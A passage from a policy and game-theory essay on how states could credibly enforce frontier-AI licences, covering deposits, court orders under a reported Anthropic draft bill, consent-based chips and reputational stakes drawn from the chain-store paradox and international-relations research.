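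The most prominent recent American proposal to involve a court, a draft bill on frontier AI that Anthropic has shown members of Congress, works quite differently. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its terms, which Politico first reported in October 2026. The government could block a model only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened a catastrophe, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

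Rogoff's central banker is more willing to act than the government. Under the draft bill, the department may decide not to go to court, and if it does go, the judge can refuse its request. The bill therefore makes backing down no harder. Merely skipping a test would probably never meet the bill's threshold, since nobody could show that the danger was imminent.

The draft does protect against wrongful or spiteful punishment, which is a real concern. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two of Anthropic's models without going to a judge, and a court later found that the government had retaliated against the company in a separate dispute. Developers might accept a licence more readily if a judge had to approve its withdrawal. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold because, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* points out, it would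 be subject to the law it is proposing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early private draft.

A court could serve as a commitment device if someone other than the government could ask it for an order. The draft already requires evaluators to report dangers to the Commerce Department. If their reports also went directly to the judge, the department could no longer protect a developer by doing nothing.

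### Money held by a third party

The device closest to Schelling's bet is a deposit. Each enforcing state would pay money to an outside institution when it signed. If an independent panel found a breach and the state didn't impose the cutoff within, say, 30 days, it would lose the money. A deposit of 5 points would pass the test for a year in year three, because the state would lose 8 + 5 = 13 points by backing down and 12 by imposing the cutoff.

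A margin of 1 point would be easy to overcome with bribes. The licensee saves 6 points by breaking the rules, and it could offer each of the three states slightly more than 1 to back down, or about 3 in total. With a deposit of 6 points, it would have to pay each state 2, or 6 in total, and would gain nothing. A deposit can't protect against every bribe, because a host state that wanted to protect its whole AI industry could pay far more.

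The forfeited money should go to an organisation outside the agreement that would insist on being paid, such as a medical charity. If it went to the other members and all three states backed down together, each would get back roughly what it lost. This is Schelling's problem of the bet that everybody agrees to cancel. The deposit should also grow each year. If dependence rose at the rate in the example, the smallest adequate deposit would be 4 points at the end of year three and nearly 9 at the end of year five. The states could tie the deposit to what their public offices spend on the licensee's products, although discounts would make spending an unreliable measure of dependence.

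*Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt, 2009) describes a scheme in which members pay a deposit first and get it back only if they later contribute what they promised. If any member fails to pay the deposit, everybody gets a refund and the scheme doesn't start, so nobody is left committed while others free-ride. The scheme relies on collecting the money in advance. The EU's original budget rules also provided for deposits, but a country had to pay one only after the ministers had voted to punish it, and no country ever paid one.

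Governments would resist escrow because it collects the money in advance. A finance minister would have to explain why a large sum was held in a foreign account as proof that the minister's successors would keep their word. Patell and Guest place escrow among the speculative options in their own field. The nearest precedent is the $400 million that ZTE placed in escrow, but it bound an offender, not a government.

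### Chips that need other countries' consent

Some researchers have proposed building the penalty into the hardware. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine AI chips with an added security processor that checks what the chip does. In one version, the chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence signed by certain states. In another, the chip follows built-in rules that can change only if the participating states approve. No country could then decide on its own to restore a banned developer's computing power.

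The technology doesn't yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust. They would have to agree on a design, watch the factories, and inspect data centres for tampering. Finke describes proposals in which states hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but doesn't rely on these proposals.

The effect of such chips depends on how many signatures are needed to keep them running. If one signature from a group of major states is enough, as Aarne and Petrie suggest to prevent abuse, a host state in the group could keep its own developer running indefinitely. If every state has to sign, any one of them could shut down another country's hospitals over an unrelated quarrel. A majority rule avoids both problems, but the three states in the example could still vote to forgive the licensee, since each would prefer that in year three.

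Under the proposal, chips could always allow certain approved work, such as running models that have passed their tests. The licensee's older models would then keep running and the untested one would stop, which is a technical version of the ban on new models. Each state loses 4 points under that ban instead of 12, so the states would be much less tempted to abandon the penalty.

Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based only on verification may be more stable than agreements with automatic rules. If one side secretly found a way around its chips' rules, the other would still be bound by the rules, whereas under a verification agreement it could respond at once. This argument assumes that the injured side is willing to respond, which is plausible when the response is to resume its own AI development. But an enforcing state that loses 12 points by responding would rather ignore a breach,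 even if verification revealed it. Automatic rules are therefore more useful in licensing than in the race that Aarne and Petrie have in mind.

A state that can make its own chips could also leave gradually by building chips without the extra processor. This would take years, and the other states would see it happening.

### What rigidity costs

A state that can't back down will sometimes punish an innocent developer. If the testers wrongly reported a breach once in twenty years, a state with no way out would lose an average of 0.6 points in year three (12 × 5%), compared with the 8 it would lose every year without a credible threat. An innocent licensee would suffer much more, losing 20 points in a full cutoff. A rival's host state might also try to provoke a false finding, knowing that the penalty would follow automatically.

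A commitment device can work without making backing down impossible. Suppose a state would lose 12 points by imposing a cutoff nine times in ten, but 30 points one time in ten, because of a war or the failure of the only other supplier. If it could never back down, it would lose 13.8 points on average after a breach. If backing down instead added a fixed 6-point loss, the state would impose the cutoff in normal times and back down in an emergency, losing 8 + 6 = 14 points instead of 30. Its average loss would fall to 12.2, and the licensee would still face a 90% chance of a cutoff, three times the chance needed to make it obey.

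The political economist Susanne Lohmann reached a similar conclusion about central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), where the government can overrule the bank but suffers a loss for doing so. This arrangement is weaker in licensing because the licensee chooses when to cheat. It could wait for an emergency to release its untested model, knowing that the state would then accept the loss from backing down. The state would have to lose more by backing down over a breach that began during an emergency, or have a milder penalty ready for such times.

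The snapback clause allowed the process to stop if the problem was solved within 30 days, which is sensible for an accident. In licensing, the same rule would also let a developer release its model early, run the tests three weeks later and escape the penalty. The exemption should therefore cover only breaches that the licensee reported itself, or require a payment. A state that restores the licence in return for an agreed payment should also keep its deposit, since losing it would discourage settlements that deter breaches.

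Commitment is also dangerous when two governments bind themselves to conflicting actions, as Schelling recognised. If the host state passed a law requiring tariffs on any country that banned its developers, and the enforcing states had deposits at stake, an accidental breach could start a trade war that nobody wanted. Publishing commitments early reduces this risk, because the second government can see the conflict before it commits itself.

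The states may also refuse to sign. Finke argues that governments want a way out of any AI agreement because their view of the technology may change quickly, and that an agreement that takes away too much sovereignty is less attractive to join and more likely to be broken. Finke recommends that a treaty limiting the training of AI models allow states to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements examined by other researchers.

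States could back down by withdrawing, so the length of the notice period matters in licensing too. If all three states gave four months' notice as soon as a breach occurred and kept the cutoff in place until they left, the licensee would lose about 4.7 points compared with obeying, less than the 6 it had saved by a year of cheating. With six months' notice, it would lose 7. Governments might accept six months' notice more readily than a deposit, but they would have to agree to continue the cutoff during the notice period.

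The penalty could still work if one of the three states refused to pay a deposit and the other two paid. The licensee would lose about 13.3 points in those two markets, which is enough to deter it as long as it can't replace more than 55% of those sales elsewhere. Two committed states would then deter it more than three uncommitted ones that would all back down in year three. Free-riding is again a problem, though, because each of the three would like to be the state that risks no money.

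### Price or delay

The table compares the devices for a state in year three, when backing down needs to cost 4 points or more.

| Device | How a state backs down | Price of backing down | Delay while the penalty is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory penalty in law | The legislature amends the law | Close to zero if the people harmed by the cutoff are popular | Two to seven months in 1998 |
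| Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them | It ignores a binding decision | Small for a state that disputes the decision | None |
| Penalty adopted unless a majority objects | It persuades the body that recommends the penalty to recommend nothing | Small | None, since the penalty never starts |
| Independent agency | It overrules the agency in public | Perhaps 4 or more if overruling needs a law | Months |
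| Court order under Anthropic's draft bill | It doesn't ask for one | None | None |
| Deposit | It loses the money | Whatever it paid in | None |
| Chips that need others' consent | It persuades the others, or builds new chips | High unless the others also want to forgive | Up to several years |

Only the deposit reliably makes a penalty harder to abandon, because the states choose the amount and the holder has every reason to keep it. An independent agency can do so if overruling it is slow and public, and chips can if at least one state with a veto wants the penalty to continue. Mandatory laws mostly delay abandonment. The delay is useful if the cutoff stays complete for more than about five months, but nearly useless if the legislature exempts the biggest customers in the first few weeks. Snapback and reversed majorities address a minority's ability to block the group, but they don't reduce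 any state's own reluctance.

The devices could be combined, with a panel of testers triggering the penalty without a vote, a law keeping it in force for at least six months, and a deposit of 6 points or more discouraging each state from ignoring it. They have to be in place before a breach. The states could easily agree in the early months, because a cutoff then means a loss of 5 points and nobody expects to lose a deposit. By year three the states would still benefit from binding themselves, but a licensee that heard they were negotiating would have good reason to release its untested model before they signed.

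## What enforcing states stand to lose by backing down

A state may have a reason to carry out its threat even if it has never paid a deposit or passed a law, because other licensees will see what it does. If it doesn't punish one developer, the next may be quicker to skip its own tests. A *reputational stake* is what an enforcing state expects to lose later because others saw it back down. In year three of the example, the state loses 4 points more by a cutoff than by ignoring the breach, so its reputational stake must be at least 4 points for it to carry out the threat.

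### Twenty towns and a chain store

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Reinhard Selten imagined a chain with a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local trader decides whether to open a competing shop, and everybody sees what happened in the earlier towns. If the trader stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the trader earns 1 by investing elsewhere. If the trader opens a shop and the chain accepts it, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war instead, both earn nothing.

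In the role of the chain store, most people would fight the first few rivals to deter the rest. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, calculates that a chain that fought seven price wars, and so deterred the next nine traders, would earn at least 45 (9 × 5), compared with 40 (20 × 2) if it never fought.

Backward induction leads to the opposite advice. In the twentieth town the chain has no later traders to deter, so it won't fight, and the trader opens a shop. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't keep anyone out of the twentieth, so the chain won't fight in the nineteenth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten accepted the logic but admitted that in the chain's place he would fight anyway, and would be surprised if it didn't work.

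A state that cuts off one licensee to deter the others faces the same difficulty. In year three it would not want to cut off the last licensee that could break the rules, because there would be no others left to deter. It therefore has no reason to make an example of the licensee before that one.

### Why a small doubt is enough

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by supposing that the traders see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars and would rather fight than share a town. Even a chain that doesn't enjoy them then has a reason to fight early on, because fighting keeps the traders uncertain and a single retreat would end their doubt. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar conclusion. In their version, as Trockel explains, the traders suspect that the chain may be unable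 to do anything but fight.

Licensees may suspect that a state has quietly arranged a second supplier, or that the law leaves its ministers no choice but to enforce it.

Kreps and Wilson's solution fits the year-three numbers well. Suppose several licensees in turn each get one chance to break the rules, and all think there is a probability *p* that the state would rather impose a cutoff than ignore a breach. As before, a licensee obeys if it puts the chance of a cutoff above 30%.

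The last licensee knows that a reluctant state has nobody left to impress, so it obeys only if *p* is above 30%. When two licensees are left, a reluctant state might act against the first in order to impress the second. It can't do so every time, because a cutoff would then tell the second licensee nothing. In the solution, the state acts just often enough that a cutoff raises the last licensee's estimate of *p* to exactly 30%. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the overall chance of a cutoff is then *p*/0.3. This is above 30% if *p* is above 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Repeating the step shows that when *n* licensees have yet to choose, the next one obeys if

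*p* > 0.3ⁿ.

A licensee obeys if its doubt exceeds 2.7% when three licensees, including itself, have yet to choose, or about 0.07% when six have. A doubt of one in a thousand is therefore enough when at least six remain. In Kreps and Wilson's own example, which uses different payoffs, the same doubt is enough when more than ten stages remain.

Suppose the licensees put *p* at 5%. If there are ten, the first eight obey, the ninth breaks the rules, and the tenth probably does too. If there are three, only the first obeys. The state is equally reluctant to cut licensees off in both cases, but with ten it gets eight to obey without having to do so.

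The number of chances to cheat matters more here than the number of companies, and a licensee that releases two models a year has many chances. Kreps and Wilson find that a single trader with many chances to open a shop would behave like many traders with one chance each.

That equivalence fails if the state is also unsure about the licensee. Some licensees might prefer a cutoff to obeying, for instance in a very close race, and others would gain by pretending they do. Kreps and Wilson compare this to a game of chicken, in which both sides keep losing because each hopes the other will give in first. A host state with several developers to protect could behave in the same way, since retaliating against one cutoff might discourage the next.

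Preparations can help even if they don't make punishment worthwhile. Kreps and Wilson argue that a chain store may only need to look as if it would fight. A mandatory-penalty law that parliament might repeal would therefore be useful if it raised *p* from 1% to 10%. At 1%, a licensee obeys only if at least four licensees have yet to choose. At 10%, every licensee but the last obeys.

Kreps and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their model. Reputation is powerful in the model partly because it is so fragile, since one retreat convinces everybody for good that the chain store is weak. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing which small doubt to assume, and game theory doesn't help with that choice. A state's purchasing records may also show its dependence so clearly that licensees have no doubt it is reluctant to punish. Even then, the reputation effect can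 survive if each licensee is unsure whether the others know.

### How many other licensees are watching

A rougher calculation avoids guessing what licensees believe at the start. Suppose that backing down makes each of the other licensees more likely to break the rules for a year, and that each violation would do 8 points of harm. With two other licensees, the state expects to lose 16 points if both become certain to cheat, and proportionally less if they only become more likely to. For the expected loss to reach 4 points, each must become at least 25 percentage points more likely to cheat (4/16). With ten other licensees, an increase of 5 percentage points is enough (4/80).

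The table gives the smallest increase that would make the state act. It also covers the two larger gaps from the discussion of commitment devices.

| Other licensees | No opposition (gap of 4) | Foreign opposition (gap of 6) | Cutoff ends a third of the harm (gap of 9.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 75 points | Impossible |
| 2 | 25 | 37.5 | 58 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12 |

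A regime with few licensees therefore has little reputational stake in enforcement, and few companies develop frontier AI. The regime could add licensees by also licensing companies that adapt frontier models, but skipping a test would then often do less than 8 points of harm.

If the other licensees were going to cheat anyway, the state has little reason to punish a violator to deter them, even if there are ten of them. A licensee that is already 90% likely to break the rules can become only 10 percentage points likelier to. The state therefore has the most to lose by backing down while most licensees still obey, and little left to lose once it has backed down twice. It also loses little if the other licensees are much easier to replace than the violator. Suppose that a breach does 8 points of harm, and that the state would suffer 12 points of harm from cutting off the violator but only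 3 from cutting off any of the others. The others would expect to be punished for a breach whatever happened to the violator, so backing down would hardly change their behaviour.

Laboratory players seem to respond less to the number of challengers they expect than the arithmetic would justify. In an experiment based on the chain-store game, players who expected four challengers fought the early ones about as often as players who expected eight. Challengers were also more likely to enter against someone they had seen back down. Perhaps governments would also defend their reputations more stubbornly than they should, which would be good for the regime. But a minister who fights too often has to explain why operations are being cancelled, while a laboratory player loses only a few dollars.

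### When the future is short

The calculation gives later violations the same weight as the present loss. A government that expects to leave office soon won't do that. Kreps and Wilson consider a chain that values each later town less than the one before, and the year-three numbers give a simple limit. By imposing a cutoff now, the state gives up 4 points. At best, this secures 8 points at every later chance to cheat. If the state gives each chance a fraction *r* of the weight of the previous one, the benefit is

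8(*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = 8*r*/(1 − *r*),

which equals 4 when *r* is one-third. Below that, a reluctant state gives way at the first breach, however many licensees are watching, and licensees obey only if they think it at least 30% likely that the state truly prefers a cutoff. If *r* is above one-half, the earlier solution holds with only small changes.

Suppose a government has an 80% chance of surviving each year and cares only about its own time in office. If a licensee gets a serious chance to cheat every three years, *r* is 0.8³, or about 0.51, and the government still has a reason to build a reputation. If the chance comes every five years, *r* is about 0.33, just under the limit, and the government no longer has that reason.

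The legal scholar Rachel Brewster makes a similar point in reply to Guzman in *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009). She argues that the reputation belongs to the state, but a government with a much shorter life decides what to do with it. She doubts that political parties solve the problem, because they also have to win the next election. A president may care more about the country's reputation in the first year of a term than during a re-election campaign, so a licensee could time its breach for the campaign.

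How long the damage lasts depends on whom observers blame. If they think a particular cabinet was timid, an election can repair most of it, so the cabinet has less reason to worry. If they blame the voters or the structure of the state, the damage lasts much longer. A retreat caused by dependence would probably do lasting damage, since the next government would inherit the same hospitals and software. But if everyone already knew about the dependence, the retreat would only confirm it. Brewster says that a reputation that hardly changes has little influence on a government's choices.

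### Whether anyone remembers a retreat

Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008), the book to which Thompson was replying, relies mainly on reputation to explain why states comply. A state obeys if keeping its good name is worth more than what it would gain by a breach. But he sees reputation as only "putting a thumb on the scale" and expects it to matter least when important security interests are at stake, when a state's name is already ruined, or when others can't tell whether it broke the rules.

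Thompson thinks reputation may be a stronger motive for punishing a violator than for obeying the rules. A government sometimes has to choose between a reputation for keeping the law and one for toughness, but punishing a proven violator gives it both. It also builds credibility, which makes other governments more willing to support it when a later case is less clear. This credibility is most valuable in a large agreement, where news travels quickly. It would offset some of the temptation to free-ride, because a state that leaves the punishing to others gains none.

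Other scholars doubt that reputations for resolve work this way. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied crises before the First World War and argued that observers attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. When a rival backs down, its opponents are pleased and assume that it had no choice, so they don't expect it to back down next time. If Mercer is right, licensees would attribute a retreat to the needs of the hospitals. But the other enforcing states would dislike the retreat and attribute it to the government's character, so the government would lose standing with them. In the all-or-nothing coalition described earlier, where each state must be about 79% sure of each of the others, that loss could matter more than the licensees' view.

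In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that German leaders judging Britain and France in the 1930s, and American and British leaders judging the Soviet Union during the Cold War, looked at their opponents' power and present interests rather than their record of carrying out threats. A licensee that reasoned this way would judge the state's threat by how many hospitals use its product today, and would care little about what the state did to a competitor two years ago. Hitler's remark to his generals in August 1939 that he had seen his enemies at Munich, and that they were worms, is well-known evidence that leaders do consider past conduct.

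Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), object that setting reputation against interests is misleading because observers learn about a state's interests partly from its past actions. This objection seems right for licensing. A past cutoff shows how much pain the government will put up with, which can't be learned from records of what a ministry spends on a model. In statistical tests, they also found that a state's behaviour in past disputes affects how likely it is to be involved in new ones. In the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, they add that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. That case is fairly close to licensing, since one government faces several possible challengers who can all see how it responds.

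A critic replied in War on the Rocks that the statistical tests may not measure a reputation for resolve. The critic also pointed out that Saddam Hussein believed the United States would act against him and resisted anyway. A reputation can make a licensee believe a threat, but it doesn't make the threatened penalty larger. A developer that would lose 25 points by delaying its model for tests and 20 from a cutoff would accept the cutoff, even if it were sure the cutoff would come.

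Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) is the most relevant study because it deals with economic sanctions. Peterson found strong evidence that targets of American sanctions threats were less likely to give in if Washington had recently backed down from a threat against another target, and weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions on another target that resisted. A state may therefore lose more by backing down once than it gains by imposing sanctions once.

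Peterson's result has another possible explanation. An administration under pressure from its exporters might back down from one threat and make the next one half-heartedly, and the second target might be reacting only to that weakness, not to the earlier retreat. The result also comes from the United States, which makes so many threats that a target always has recent examples to look at. A licensing regime may go years without a breach, which would leave licensees with few examples to learn from.

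Later work has moved towards Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's view. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that reputations exist and attach to both states and leaders. It argues that leaders can also build a reputation abroad through their actions at home. Soviet officials were reportedly impressed when President Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981. An enforcing state could likewise show foreign licensees that its threats are credible by punishing one of its own AI companies.

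The punishment would have to involve a large loss for the state to show its willingness to punish. If a state loses 3 points by imposing a cutoff but avoids losing 8, even a very reluctant state will impose it, so licensees learn nothing about what it would do if the loss were 12.

### What voters do to a leader who retreats

Leaders who back down may also lose support at home. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon proposed that voters punish leaders who make a public threat and then give way, a penalty he called an *audience cost*. A leader who would face this penalty has a reason to carry out the threat, and the other side, knowing this, has a reason to believe it. Fearon expected democracies to gain more from this than dictatorships, because democratic leaders are easier to remove.

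Audience costs are hard to observe directly because leaders who expect them avoid backing down. Michael Tomz measured them with survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked over a thousand American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back and then done nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, although the outcome was the same. The gap was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and many of those who disapproved were worried about the country's reputation.

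Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argue in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that the domestic political penalties for backing down rarely matter in real crises. Leaders usually keep their threats vague so that they can retreat without embarrassment. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches the leader's earlier statements, and foreign governments often don't understand how another country's voters think.

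Their first objection is weaker for licensing because the agreement spells out the cutoff in advance, but their second is stronger. Tomz compared a leader who broke a promise with one who never made it, whereas a minister in year three has to compare breaking the promise with disrupting hospitals. Even if 16% more voters disapproved of a retreat, many more might disapprove of cancelled operations. A previous government may also have made the promise, so voters would have little reason to blame the present one for breaking it. Audience costs would probably be much higher if the minister had publicly repeated the threat just before the breach.

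### Getting a name for cutting suppliers off

A state that is quick to cut off suppliers may get a reputation as an unreliable partner. A licence is both a threat and a promise that the developer can sell as long as it obeys. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms than countries that break them. Developers might likewise ask for higher prices from a state that punishes on thin evidence, or refuse to build data centres there.

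The state's loss from other suppliers' distrust after a cutoff must be subtracted from its reputational stake. If that loss were 2 points, the stake would have to be worth 6 points instead of 4 to justify the cutoff, just as it would with foreign opposition. Distrust can also leave the regime with few or no licensed developers, because those that fear a mistaken cutoff may give up their licences.

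A cutoff that punishes a proven breach shouldn't frighten honest suppliers much, and it might reassure those that paid for their own tests. A government is more likely to gain than lose from a cutoff if independent testers have confirmed the breach and it treats its own developers the same way. It loses most if it uses a cutoff to settle a tariff dispute.

Brewster adds a difficulty for regimes that need many members. If a government backs down, other states might punish it by leaving it out of future agreements, but they also hurt themselves if the problem affects everybody. Her example is climate treaties, where losing a member could do more harm than its breach. A licensing coalition that expelled a lenient member would also lose that member's market, giving the licensee one more place to sell.

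### Whether reputation could hold the great powers to an AI agreement

In the pessimistic scenario described earlier, Finke assumes that great powers would keep an agreement limiting AI model training mainly to protect their reputations. This reputation differs slightly from an enforcing state's, because it rests on keeping a promise to hold back rather than a promise to punish somebody else.

Finke adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that a power gains 10 points once by secretly training a larger model, then loses 2 points a year because others offer it worse terms. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that it stops needing the others, it expects to lose 20 points in all (2/0.1), so it keeps the agreement. If the chance is one in four, it expects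 to lose only 8, so it cheats. A government that believed the larger model would soon make it self-sufficient would be in the second position, and such governments are the most tempted to cheat.

The small number of parties is less of a problem here than in licensing. Only two powers are at the frontier, but they deal with each other constantly over trade, arms and Taiwan, so each would have many later occasions to remember a broken promise. Brewster doubts that distrust spreads so easily from one subject to another. She suggests that a newly elected green party might keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor and trade treaties worse. If Beijing concluded that Washington breaks AI agreements but keeps trade agreements, a broken AI promise wouldn't affect most of their later dealings.

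The limits Guzman places on reputation's influence also apply here. He expects reputation to matter least in security, and an agreement to hold back frontier AI would affect each power's security. A hidden training run can't damage a state's reputation until somebody discovers it, so reputation's effect would depend on inspections that make discovery likely.

Under Finke's withdrawal clause, a great power could cite extraordinary circumstances, give four months' notice and resume training without breaking a promise. Other governments might still resent it, especially if the circumstances looked invented, and the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the damage to the power's reputation would surely be smaller than from a secret breach. Reputation may therefore persuade a great power to leave openly instead of cheating, which would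 usefully give the others four months' warning, but reputation gives it much less reason to stay.
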